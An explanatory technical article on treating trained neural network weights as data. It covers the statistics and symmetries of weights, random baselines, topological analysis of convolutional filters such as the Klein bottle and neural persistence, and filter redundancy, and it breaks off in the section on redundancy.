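# Analysing neural network weights as data to find features and anomalous units

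## What it means to treat weights as data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm starts them at random values and adjusts them, example by example, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The result is a large table of numbers, which one can study as a statistician studies any other table, by plotting the values, looking for groups, measuring how crowded each region is and picking out the outliers. In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) call the study of how networks function a problem in data analysis, for two reasons. Features differ in density, meaning that some patterns occur among the weights far more often than others, and trained networks contain anomalous and spurious elements, which an analyst can recognise only by comparing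 each element with the rest.

### Units, filters and matrices

A neuron, the basic part of a network, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) and no bias. The input (1, 2) gives 3 + 8 = 11, so the neuron outputs 11. The input (1, −2) gives 3 − 8 = −5, so it outputs 0. Each neuron in the next layer receives this output multiplied by an outgoing weight. A layer's weight matrix contains the incoming weights of all its neurons, with one row per neuron.

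Networks for images mostly use convolution instead. A filter, say a 3×3 grid of weights, slides over the picture. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel under the grid by the corresponding weight and adds the products. The sums form a new picture, called a channel. A later layer receives many channels, so each of its filters needs one 3×3 grid, called a spatial filter, for every input channel. A layer that turns c channels into d channels has c × d spatial filters. A "unit" is either a neuron or one output channel of a convolutional layer, together with its incoming and outgoing weights.

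### Choosing the data point

Treating a network's weights as a table of data requires choosing what each row represents, and there is no obvious choice. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson used one spatial filter per row. They trained 100 small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Each network had 64 filters in its first layer, and each filter was a single 3×3 grid because a grey-scale image has only one channel. This gave them 6,400 filters of nine weights each, which they treated as points in nine-dimensional space. They then studied the density and shape of this set of points with tools from topology.

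The second layer of the same networks had 32 filters reading 64 channels. One can cut up its weights in several ways:

| Data point | Points per network | Numbers per point |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | 18,432 | 1 |
| Spatial filter | 2,048 | 9 |
| Unit (incoming weights) | 32 | 576 |
| Whole weight matrix | 1 | 18,432 |

Small points are numerous enough to estimate density well, but they lose their context. For example, you can't tell from a single 3×3 grid which channel it is applied to. Larger points keep that context, but there are fewer of them, and thirty-two points in 576 dimensions are far too few to estimate a density. Even spatial filters can be too few. The first layer of VGG16, a well-known image classifier, has only 192, and Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson could find no significant structure in them. Pooling filters from many networks provides enough points, but the results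 then describe a training recipe more than any one network.

The largest possible data point is an entire network. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that works at this scale, using collections of trained models as data sets and treating weights as a new kind of data alongside images and text.

Early researchers used the smallest possible data point, the single weight. Hanson and Burr, in *What connectionist models learn* (1990), analysed several networks that were large for the time to see how learning and representation interact. Bellido and Fiesler (1993) asked *Do Backpropagation trained neural networks have normal weight distributions?* Dai, Arulkumaran et al. (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, summarise both works as finding generally non-normal distributions, based on goodness-of-fit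 tests, skew (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails). But *Connectionist Quantization Functions*, by Lundin, Fiesler and Moerland, cites the 1993 paper, which Fiesler also co-wrote, as finding that weights follow a Gaussian-like distribution, with many small values and few large ones. The two accounts are probably compatible, since a roughly bell-shaped distribution can still fail a normality test, often because its tails hold too many large values.

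Published results partly disagree on whether trained weights follow a Gaussian distribution. *Extended critical regimes of deep neural networks* (2022) fitted 699 weight matrices from 10 pretrained networks with a family of distributions whose tail index equals 2 for a Gaussian and falls as the tails grow heavier. Over 99.72% of the fitted indices were below 1.95. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) reports that most weights of large models are Gaussian, but for 36 layers with unusually sharp distributions, it computed kurtosis after discarding every weight more than three standard deviations out. That step removes the tail in dispute, so for those layers the result describes only the body of the distribution. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) found heavy tails in the lower layers of a network and nearly Gaussian weights higher up. It suggests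 this is because a low-level filter has a few very large weights inside the patch of image it responds to and near-zero weights outside it. A histogram cannot show this arrangement because it discards each weight's position; showing it requires data points that each contain more than one number.

### Length, angle and principal directions

Most analysis of such points uses four tools. Suppose a layer has three units with two incoming weights each: A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, −3).

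The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A has norm √(9 + 16) = 5, B has 10 and C has 5. Some papers instead use the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, which is 7 for A. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two norms. For A and B this gives (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, which means they have the same direction. For A and C it gives (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, which means they are at a right angle. A value of −1 would mean opposite directions.

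Singular value decomposition (SVD) treats the three rows as one matrix and finds which input directions it amplifies. An input of length 1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) produces the sums 5, 10 and 0 in the three units, which is an output of length √125, or about 11.2. The input (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the first, produces 0, 0 and 5, an output of length 5. These two lengths are the singular values. Each belongs to a pair of directions, one for the input and one for the output, and adding the two pairs, each multiplied by its singular value, rebuilds the matrix exactly. The first pair accounts for 125 of the total squared weight of 150, or 83%.

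Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average point, here (4.33, 3), then finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. For these three units the first component points along (0.15, 0.99) and accounts for 95% of the variance, whereas SVD gave (0.6, 0.8). The results differ because PCA measures distance from the average unit and SVD measures it from zero, so an analyst who reports "the main direction" of a layer has to say which method produced it.

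### Two changes that leave the function alone

All four tools rely on the assumption that differences between numbers reflect differences between units, which is often false. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys ways to change a network's weights without changing its output on any input. Two of these changes matter most here.

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units computes f(x) = Σ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j, bⱼ its bias and aⱼ its outgoing weights. Because the order of terms does not affect a sum, reordering the hidden units leaves f unchanged, provided that each unit keeps its own weights and bias. A layer of 64 units has 64! orderings, about 10⁸⁹, and each gives a different table of weights for the same function. This permutation symmetry holds whenever all units in the layer use the same activation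 function.

Scaling symmetry requires ReLU or a similar activation function. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, so a unit's contribution stays the same if its incoming weights are multiplied by that constant and its outgoing weights are divided by it. For example, a unit with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2 contributes 7 × 2 = 14 on the input (1, 1). With incoming weights (30, 40) and outgoing weight 0.2, it contributes 70 × 0.2 = 14, and the two versions agree on every other input too. The incoming norm, however, has risen from 5 to 50. If the unit has a bias, the bias must grow by the same factor, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. A tanh unit allows only a change of sign in both its incoming and outgoing weights.

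This is a serious problem for outlier tests. In a layer where most units have incoming norms near 5, a test that ranks units by incoming norm would flag the version with norm 50 and pass the version with norm 5, although they are the same unit. Someone who had tampered with a unit could also hide it from this test by shrinking its incoming weights to a typical norm and enlarging its outgoing weights to compensate. The product of the incoming and outgoing norms is a safer statistic, since it is 10 in both versions. Cosine similarity between incoming weights is also safe, because it ignores length. Singular values are unsafe because they depend on scale. In the layer with units A, B and C, halving B's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged but lowers the largest singular value from 11.2 to 7.1.

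In practice, training often narrows the ambiguity. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, is smallest for this unit when its incoming and outgoing norms are equal, at about 3.16 each, so training with enough of it pushes units towards balance. Analysts can rely on this somewhat if they know how the network was trained, but much less if the file's origin is unknown.

The arbitrary order of units causes trouble mainly when one compares networks. Unit 17 in one network need not correspond to unit 17 in another, even if both networks learned the same features, so subtracting one weight matrix from the other entry by entry yields mostly noise. Statistics that treat the units as an unordered set avoid this problem, so one can pool first-layer filters from 100 networks without matching them first.

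Other components also allow weights to change without changing what the network computes. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's signal to a standard spread, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number has no effect, and the outgoing weights need no adjustment. Zhao and colleagues note that in the attention layers of language models, one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key weights. Individual entries of the query and key matrices therefore mean little, and an analyst should look at the product of the two.

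### Centring and normalising

The usual remedy is to bring all points to a common form before comparing them. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) normalises the parameters of ReLU networks before comparing the networks. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson centred each spatial filter by subtracting the mean of its nine weights, then divided it by its norm. Dai and colleagues say that removing the mean exposes the relative spatial structure. For example, centring a filter with rows (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) gives −1 along the top, 0 in the middle and 1 along the bottom, which is a detector of horizontal edges. Centring a filter with rows of 11s, 12s and 13s gives the same result.

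Both steps discard information. Centring is not a symmetry of the network, because the filter with 11s, 12s and 13s responds strongly to plain brightness and the centred one does not respond to it. Normalising gives a near-zero filter the same length as a strong one, so a filter that training never changed becomes a noise vector as long as any trained filter. Anyone looking for dead or untrained filters has to record the norms before dividing by them. In deeper layers, normalising each grid separately also erases the relative strengths of a unit's 64 spatial filters, which show which channels the unit depends on. The scaling symmetry applies only to the unit as a whole.

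Batch normalisation calls for a different correction. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured the connections between channels after dividing the weights by the standard deviation that the normalisation step had stored and multiplying them by its learned scale, so that the numbers reflected the connections the network uses.

### Random baselines

Pure noise also has structure. Among a few thousand random points, some will lie close together and others far out, and a clustering algorithm run on them will return clusters. A finding about weights therefore needs to be compared with the same statistic computed on weights that cannot contain the effect.

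Filan and colleagues investigated whether networks divide into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They represented each network as a graph, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link, and used an algorithm to split the neurons into 12 clusters. To score the split, they calculated the share of each cluster's total link strength that goes to neurons outside it, then added the 12 shares. A lower total, called the n-cut, means the clusters are more cleanly divided.

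Untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, and most trained ones had lower n-cuts. But training also changes the overall distribution of weights, and any unevenness in that distribution can lower the n-cut. Each trained network was therefore compared with 50 copies of itself in which the weights within every layer had been shuffled. The copies have the same weights as the original in a different arrangement. If the original's n-cut is lower than those of all 50 copies, its p-value is 1 in 51, about 0.02.

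The results depended on the baseline. Before pruning (the removal of the smallest weights), L1 and L2 penalties on the weights made networks more clusterable than at initialisation, but less clusterable relative to their own shuffles. Much of the apparent structure in these networks came from the distribution of weight sizes. Large image classifiers trained on ImageNet did beat the harder shuffle baseline, reliably scoring better than 99 of 100 shuffles. Pruning sets most weights to zero, and an ordinary shuffle scatters those zeros, so *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) added a baseline that shuffles only the non-zero weights and keeps the wiring fixed. Each baseline rules out one explanation, so the strength of a result depends on the hardest baseline it has beaten.

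A match with the baseline can also mislead. Dai and colleagues scored filters by the entropy of their spatial frequencies, a measure of disorder, and compared them with filters from randomly initialised networks, which score near the maximum. A filter with one sharp, localised spot also scores near the maximum, though it may be useful, because the test detects broad patterns but barely detects small ones.

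Random weights can also serve as a baseline for how well a network performs. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson froze the first layer of a network at random Gaussian values and trained the rest on MNIST. The network reached about 99% accuracy, as did a normally trained one. On photographs of house numbers, which neither network had seen in training, the frozen one scored 12% and the normal one 11%. So for a task as easy as MNIST, good performance is not evidence that the first layer contains learned structure.

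### Weights and activations as evidence

The main alternative to studying weights is to run inputs through the network and record its activations, the outputs of its units. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson draw a rough analogy in which weights are the coefficients of the computation and activations are its results. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) liken weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program. They also point out that neuroscientists who map the connections between neurons would very much like to know the strength of each connection. In an artificial network, researchers can read those strengths directly from the weights.

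A network's weights, biases and architecture together determine its output on every possible input. Activations show only how it behaves on the inputs the analyst ran, so they can miss behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. Weight analysis also needs no input data, which helps when a model's owner has released the weights but not the training set.

Weights lack context. A weight of 0.8 between two hidden channels means very little until one knows what the input channel responds to, which usually requires activations or images built to excite the unit. The problem is worse when several features share a unit. Weights also don't show how often an input occurs, and a large weight from a unit that never fires has no effect. There are also a great many weights, so Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest and admitted that they did not know how much the many small ones mattered.

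Size is an uncertain guide to importance. Dai and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Zhang and co-workers reset one layer at a time in trained image classifiers to earlier values. The later layers had changed a great deal during training, as measured by norm, yet the networks kept working when the experimenters reset those layers to their random starting values.

Non-linear steps such as ReLU cause a subtler failure. To see how a unit depends on units two layers back, one can multiply the two weight matrices and ignore the ReLU between them. Voss and colleagues tried this on a boundary detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The unit responds equally to a change from fine to coarse texture and from coarse to fine. High-frequency texture excites it in some positions and inhibits it in others, depending on the image, and these two effects cancel in the multiplied weights.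 The result is close to zero even though the connection is strong. Recording activations on a few suitable images would have revealed the connection.

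## The density and shape of the set of filters

Once centred and normalised, all 3×3 filters lie on the surface of a sphere in eight-dimensional space, because centring removes one of the nine dimensions. Random Gaussian filters spread evenly over this surface. If trained filters concentrate in one part of it, topological data analysis can describe the shape of that part. This family of methods is used to find how many pieces a shape has, whether it contains loops and whether it encloses hollow spaces.

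Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson had in mind a shape that Carlsson and three co-workers had found in 2008 when studying small patches of photographs. The most common patches lie near three overlapping circles, which lie on a surface called the Klein bottle. A filter responds most strongly to patches that resemble it, so the filters of a network trained on images might be arranged in the same way.

### Edges, lines and the Klein bottle

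The nine cells of a filter have coordinates x and y, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. An edge detector at angle θ has the weight cos θ · x + sin θ · y in each cell. At θ = 0° its columns hold −1, 0 and 1, so it responds to a change in brightness from left to right. At 90° it responds to a vertical change, at 180° its columns hold 1, 0 and −1, and at 360° it is the same filter as at 0°. The patterns x and y have equal norms and are at right angles to each other, so after normalisation these filters form an exact circle of radius 1, called the primary circle.

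The Klein bottle adds lines to the edges. Beketov and Snopov (2026), in *Reparameterization through coverings and topological weight priors*, write the whole family with two angles:

F(x, y) = sin φ · t + cos φ · (2t² − 1), where t = cos θ · x + sin θ · y

At φ = 90° only the first term remains, which gives the primary circle. At φ = 0° and θ = 0° the columns hold 1, −1 and 1, so the filter detects vertical lines. Angles in between give mixtures of edge and line. Two independent angles normally describe the surface of a doughnut, but here adding 180° to θ and reversing the sign of φ gives the same filter, so one half of the doughnut repeats the other with a twist. Removing the repeats leaves a Klein bottle, a closed surface that cannot fit into three dimensions without passing through itself. Holding θ at 0° or 90° while φ makes a full turn gives two secondary circles, each of which crosses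 the primary circle twice.

### From a cloud of points to a shape

After centring and normalising, the procedure discards points in sparse regions. It measures the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour and keeps the fraction p of points with the shortest distances. This distance is short where points are crowded. For example, among eight points in a plane, four might form a square, two stand alone, and two form a close pair far from the rest.

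| Point | Position | Distance to nearest neighbour | Distance to second nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| D | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| E | (3, 0) | 2 | 2.24 |
| F | (0, 4) | 3 | 3.16 |
| G | (5, 5) | 0.5 | 5.10 |
| H | (5, 5.5) | 0.5 | 5.22 |

With k = 2 and p = 0.5, the cut keeps the four points with the smallest values in the last column, which are the corners of the square. With k = 1 and the same p, G and H are the densest points and take two of the four places, so only two corners remain and the square is lost. The value of k therefore determines how many similar points a pattern needs to count as common.

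The Mapper algorithm then turns the surviving points into a graph. The analyst picks a "lens", a function that gives each point a number, and cuts the range of those numbers into overlapping intervals. Within each interval, a clustering algorithm groups points that are close together. Each group becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if they share a point, which can happen because the intervals overlap. Suppose the points form a ring and the lens is their left-to-right position. The leftmost and rightmost intervals each contain one group, and each middle interval contains an upper and a lower group, so the linked nodes form a ring. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson used two lenses, the first two principal components, and usually 30 intervals with an overlap of two thirds.

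Persistent homology then checks the shape without lenses or intervals. In its common Vietoris–Rips form, analysts link every pair of points no further apart than r, fill in each triangle whose three sides are present, and track the separate pieces and loops as r grows from zero. The four corners of the square are separate until r = 1, when the sides appear and form a loop. At r = 1.41 the diagonals appear and the triangles fill the square, ending the loop after a lifetime of 0.41. A barcode draws one bar for each piece or loop, as long as its lifetime. Analysts usually treat long bars as structure and short ones as noise. For the ideal circle of edge detectors, sampled densely, the loop appears almost at once and lasts until r = √3, or about 1.73, when three evenly spaced points are close enough to be linked.

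### Circles in trained networks

With k = 200 and p = 0.3, the density cut kept 1,920 of the 6,400 first-layer filters from the MNIST networks. The Mapper graph of these filters is a ring, and the average filters around it are edges whose direction rotates steadily. The barcode has one long bar for a loop and one for a connected piece, as expected for a circle. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also found the circle in networks with other layer sizes and in networks with only one convolutional layer. In the second layers of the original 100 networks, the circle was very weak, even after a cut that kept only a tenth of the 204,800 filters.

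Results were less uniform for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. In networks trained on grey-scale versions of the photographs, the first-layer filters had formed five clusters and no significant circle by the end of training. The second layer of these networks did contain the circle. It was visible in the Mapper graph of a single network, but a clear barcode required pooling 100 networks. Filters in depthwise convolutions also tend to form clusters, as the first-layer filters did here.

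Snapshots taken during training partly explain the missing circle. In the grey-scale networks, the first-layer circle appeared after 400 training batches and had broken apart by 500. A circle began to form in the second layer at around 2,000 batches. With colour images, the first-layer circle appeared at 300 batches, broke apart at 500 and returned at 1,500 with fainter structures inside it. The second layer had a circle by 1,000 batches. An analyst who looked at the first layer only once could therefore report a circle or no circle, depending on when training stopped.

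The filters in the colour networks also formed more complicated shapes. A looser density cut revealed the three circles known from photographs: one strong primary circle and two weaker secondary ones. In 82 networks without max-pooling (a step that shrinks each channel by keeping only local maxima), the filters formed two circles that crossed at two points. One was the primary circle. The other was stronger and mixed edges, lines and less regular patterns, and the two researchers had not seen it before.

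VGG16 was trained on ImageNet and has 13 convolutional layers, all but the first with enough filters for this analysis. In layers 2 to 12 the primary circle was the dominant structure, while in layer 13 a different circle dominated. Layers 5, 6, 8, 11, 12 and 13 also contained patterns with no counterpart on the Klein bottle. In VGG19, a similar but slightly deeper network, the circle from VGG16's layer 13 was already dominant in layer 5. The evidence for these deeper layers is weaker than the evidence for MNIST because it consists only of Mapper graphs, whereas for MNIST a barcode supports the graph.

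These circles in the deeper layers are surprising because filters from the second layer onward act on channels that already mark the presence of some feature, rather than on pixels. An edge pattern in such a filter measures how that feature changes across a small area of the image, and the circle means that the most common spatial filters measure such changes in every direction.

### The circle and generalisation

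Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson suggest that a network with a simple set of filters should handle unfamiliar data better, because a simple structure is unlikely to fit only one data set. To test this, they fixed the first layer of an MNIST network to evenly spaced filters from the ideal circle and trained the rest. This network also reached about 99% on MNIST. On SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, it scored 28%, compared with 12% for the network with the frozen random layer and 11% for the normally trained one described earlier.

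Each figure is the average of three runs, with no measure of spread. There are ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. The ideal circle raises the network's accuracy from roughly that level to one that is still poor. The comparison with random filters rules out freezing the layer as a sufficient explanation, but the gain may come from how the filters handle brightness. Every filter on the ideal circle has weights that sum to zero, so it does not respond to uniform brightness. Neither of the other first layers has this property, and brightness varies much more in the house-number photographs than in MNIST digits. Testing random filters with their means removed would have shown how much of the gain comes from removing the response to brightness and how much from the circle.

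The normally trained network scored 11%, even though first-layer filters from networks of this type formed the circle on MNIST when pooled and cut to the densest 30%. Having a circle among the most common filters is evidently not enough to help a network on new data, but a first layer made up only of filters on the circle may help.

With k = 100 and p = 0.1, the longest loop had a lifetime of 1.27 after training on SVHN and 1.10 after training on MNIST. A network trained on SVHN also scored 54% on MNIST, far better than any network trained on MNIST scored on SVHN. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they amount to one comparison between two data sets. SVHN is also more varied than MNIST, which alone could explain the better transfer. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also found that lifetime and test accuracy rose together during training, but this would be true of any two quantities that training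 tends to increase.

The most practical result came from giving the network the responses of 64 ideal edge filters at every pixel, along with the image. This made training about twice as fast on MNIST and 3.5 times as fast on SVHN. Filters from the Klein bottle helped less, but both sets did better than random filters. This supports the claim that edges are useful features for such images, which is weaker than the claim that the shape of a layer's filters predicts generalisation.

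### How much depends on the settings

The values of k and p changed from one experiment to the next:

| Filters | k | p | Points kept | Shape found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layer 1 | 200 | 0.3 | 1,920 of 6,400 | Circle |
| MNIST, layer 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 20,480 of 204,800 | Very weak circle |
| CIFAR-10 grey, layer 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 3,200 of 6,400 | Five clusters |
| CIFAR-10 grey, layer 2 | 15 | 0.1 | 20,480 of 204,800 | Circle |
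| CIFAR-10 colour, layer 1 | 200 | 0.14 | about 1,613 of 11,520 | Circle |
| CIFAR-10 colour, layer 1 | 100 | 0.35 | about 4,032 of 11,520 | Three circles |

The last two rows describe the same filters and are consistent, since a looser cut can reveal fainter structure around a dense core. But a description of the layer's shape is meaningful only if it states the cut. What counts as dense also depends on k. With k = 200 and 100 pooled networks, a pattern must occur about twice per network to count as common. With k = 15, sixteen near-copies among more than 200,000 filters can be enough.

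The cut also removes most of the data, between 50% and 90% in these experiments. The discarded points include noise, such as filters that training left in a random state, but also rare filters that may matter to the network. Entropy tests target the random filters more directly. The circle describes the most frequent patterns, so an analyst looking for anomalous units needs the discarded points instead. The same distances can rank these points, since the most isolated ones have the largest values. With k = 1, however, two copies of the same unusual filter, like G and H, both get small distances because each is the other's nearest neighbour.

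The choice of lens added another degree of freedom. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson say that their results also hold with other lenses, but that they present only principal components, partly because these "often gave the best-looking graphs". Selecting a view for its appearance favours clean shapes. Topaz (2026), in *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims*, explains that this problem can be serious because small changes in parameters can substantially change a Mapper graph. He also cites a theorem that, for any data set and any target graph, some choice of parameters produces that graph. He surveyed thirteen published Mapper analyses and found that only one compared the graph's structure with a random baseline.

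Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson report no barcodes for untrained or shuffled filters. Untrained filters would be an easy baseline to beat, because they cover the sphere evenly and have no preferred loop. Shuffling the nine weights inside each trained filter would give a harder one. Topaz uses a still harder baseline. He draws Gaussian points with the same variances and correlations as the real data and runs the entire analysis on them, including the lenses and the clustering. He applied this to four published Mapper analyses, of breast cancer genes, votes in Congress, basketball players and brain tumours. After he accounted for groups consisting of a single outlier, none of the four showed significantly more separation between groups than the baseline.

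His statistic measures the separation of groups, but the same baseline also suits loops, and it is a demanding one for filters. Suppose most of the variance among the filters lies in two directions, the horizontal and vertical gradients. Gaussian noise with that covariance lies close to a plane, and dividing each point by its length pushes the points onto a circle. A long bar would then appear in the barcode of pure noise. The edge filters would still be real, but the circle would add little to a principal component analysis, which already shows that the filters are mostly gradients in all directions. This objection applies less to the three-circle shape, because the plane of gradients contains no line filters.

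Some tests are designed for barcodes. *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) proposes a way to calculate, for each loop, the probability that noise alone would produce one so persistent. The method relies on conjectures about the distribution of noise loops, and its results need a correction because one barcode contains many loops. *A Universal Law of Large Numbers for Extreme Cycles* (2026) addresses how persistent the longest-lived noise loop can become. It defines persistence as the scale at which a loop disappears divided by the scale at which it appears, not the difference between them. By this measure, the loop in the square would have a persistence of 1.41, which would stay the same if all the distances doubled.

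*Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (Robinson and Turner, 2013) proposes a test that can compare whole groups of networks. It measures how far apart the groups' barcodes are, then shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance produces an equally clear split. The 100 MNIST networks could supply ten barcodes, each from ten networks, and 100 untrained networks could supply another ten. Repeating the analysis on such subsets would also check its stability, as would varying k and p over a grid and reporting the loop's lifetime at every setting. A circle that survives most of the grid is better evidence about the filters than one that appears at only a few settings, which may be a product of the search.

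### Neural persistence

Persistent homology can also summarise a whole layer in one number, with no density cut and no choice of lens. *Neural Persistence* (Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues, 2018) treats a layer as a graph with a link from every input neuron to every output neuron. The strength of a link is the absolute value of its weight divided by the largest absolute weight in the network, so all strengths lie between 0 and 1. The neurons start out separate, and the method adds the links one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Whenever a link of strength w joins two separate groups of neurons, the method records 1 − w. Neural persistence is the square root of the sum of the squares of the recorded values.

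For example, a layer with two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, c and d, might have link strengths of 1.0 for a–c, 0.6 for b–c, 0.5 for b–d and 0.2 for a–d. Links are added from strongest to weakest, and each one that joins two separate groups is recorded as 1 minus its strength. The first three links do this, giving 0, 0.4 and 0.5, and they form a maximum spanning tree. The last link adds nothing because its neurons are already connected. The layer's value is the square root of the sum of the squared records, √(0.16 + 0.25), or about 0.64. Networks of different sizes can be compared by dividing each layer's value by its largest possible value and averaging over the layers.

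Rieck and colleagues found that this number separates trained single-layer classifiers from random matrices. Classifiers whose training had failed looked like random Gaussian matrices. On MNIST, the value increased with batch normalisation and dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), two common techniques for improving training. The main application was deciding when to stop training. Engineers usually set some data aside and stop when the network's error on it no longer falls. Rieck and colleagues instead stopped when neural persistence no longer rose, which required no held-out data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this rule ended training half an epoch earlier on average (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points.

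A simpler property of the weights may explain these results. Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, proved bounds showing that the measure depends mainly on the largest weight in each row and column of the matrix. Those maxima depend on the variance of the weights and on whether large weights concentrate on a few neurons. To separate the two effects, Girrbach and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix, which keeps the variance but destroys the concentration.

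Shuffling the weights of single-layer classifiers changed their neural persistence considerably. The large weights in such a classifier mark the informative pixels, so shuffling destroys a meaningful arrangement. In networks with two to four layers, shuffling the first layer usually had an effect as well. In later layers the change was mostly below 0.02, about as much as the value varies between training runs. The effect was not statistically significant in any layer that did not receive the input directly.

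With arrangement ruled out, the remaining explanation is the variance of the weights. Among single-layer classifiers trained on the same data set, the logarithm of the variance accounted for about 99% of the differences in neural persistence. In deeper networks the relation was roughly linear. Variance also worked about as well as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training. It trained networks for two epochs longer on average, with a small gain in accuracy. Rieck and colleagues had tested a simpler stopping rule, based on a norm of all the weights, and found that it never triggered a stop. On that evidence they reasonably concluded that neural persistence captures something beyond the size of the weights, but they had not tested variance.

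The shuffling result means only that neural persistence does not detect structure in later layers. A different statistic may detect it. Filan and colleagues' n-cut, for example, distinguished large image classifiers from their shuffled copies.

Girrbach and colleagues proposed a replacement called deep graph persistence. It standardises the weights in each layer, which reduces the influence of variance, and follows paths through the entire network. A path is as strong as its weakest connection, and each pair of input and output neurons takes the value of its strongest path. The new measure no longer tracks variance, yet it was no better as a stopping rule. It was more useful for detecting corrupted images. In batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, it detected the corruption 51% of the time, compared with 38% for the best competing method. However, this task requires multiplying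 the weights by the network's activations, so the method is no longer data-free.

Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, also compared topological measures with simpler ones, but treated whole units as data points. He trained the same network on Fashion-MNIST with correct labels, with randomly shuffled labels and with labels reshuffled every epoch, running each condition five times. He normalised each unit's incoming weights to length 1, treated the results as a cloud of points, and added up the lifetimes of all the cloud's loops. In the third layer, the total was higher with correct labels than with shuffled or reshuffled labels in all five runs. But with five pairs of runs, the test he used cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, and after correction for multiple comparisons the p-value was 0.44.

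He also tried to identify the type of labels from the first five epochs. He was right 60% of the time using topological measures, 67% using conventional ones, such as norms, singular values and training loss, and 60% using both. With 15 networks these differences mean little, but there is no sign that the topological measures added information.

### Using the shapes as priors

Researchers can also build these shapes into a network before training. Love, Filippenko and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Deep Learning*, designed convolutional layers whose filters are fixed at points on the primary circle or the Klein bottle. In a second type of layer, each channel has a position on the circle or the Klein bottle, and only channels with nearby positions can connect. Love and colleagues report that networks with these layers learn faster, learn from less data and generalise better than ordinary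 convolutional networks. *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same two types of layer.

A Bayesian prior is a gentler constraint than fixing the filters. It assigns a probability to every possible set of weights before training, and the data can then override it. Beketov and Snopov propose priors concentrated on the Klein bottle, which they call "topological weight priors". They would train a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, to produce useful filters and use its output as the prior for a new network. A variational autoencoder compresses each example to a few coordinates and learns to rebuild the example from them. These coordinates normally lie in flat space, but Beketov and Snopov worked out how to place them on a Klein bottle.

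Their paper also contains a test that any claimed Klein bottle among trained weights should pass. They sampled 500 filters from the two-angle formula and computed persistent homology twice, with arithmetic modulo 2 and modulo 3. Modulo 2, a Klein bottle has two loops and one enclosed hollow, the same as the surface of a doughnut. Modulo 3, it has one loop and no hollow, while the doughnut's counts stay the same. Finding three circles, as Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson did, is consistent with a Klein bottle but does not show that the filters fill the surface between the circles.

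Beketov and Snopov have not yet tested their autoencoder for its proposed use, as a prior for the filters of a convolutional network. They tried to train it on Klein bottle filters but found this difficult with shallow networks. Instead, they demonstrated it on 100,000 artificial images, each showing a circle drawn on a square whose edges join up as a Klein bottle. The model reconstructed these images more accurately than one with doughnut-shaped coordinates, but less accurately than one with ordinary flat coordinates.

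## How many distinct filters a network has

The densest regions among a network's filters contain many that are nearly alike, which raises the question of how many distinct filters the network needs. A layer is redundant to the extent that some of its filters can be rebuilt from others without loss of function. Researchers measure this by comparing filters with one another, rebuilding them from a small set of templates, or removing some and testing the network's accuracy. The count depends heavily on the method, because each method uses a different rule for when one filter can replace another.

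### Similarity and reconstruction

The simplest method computes the cosine similarity of every pair of centred filters and treats pairs above a threshold as copies. The threshold has to suit the filter size. Two random 3×3 filters have a similarity above 0.7 about once in 56 pairs, so a layer of 2,048 random spatial filters would contain about 37,000 such pairs. For random 7×7 filters, which have 49 weights, a similarity that high occurs about once in 90 million pairs.

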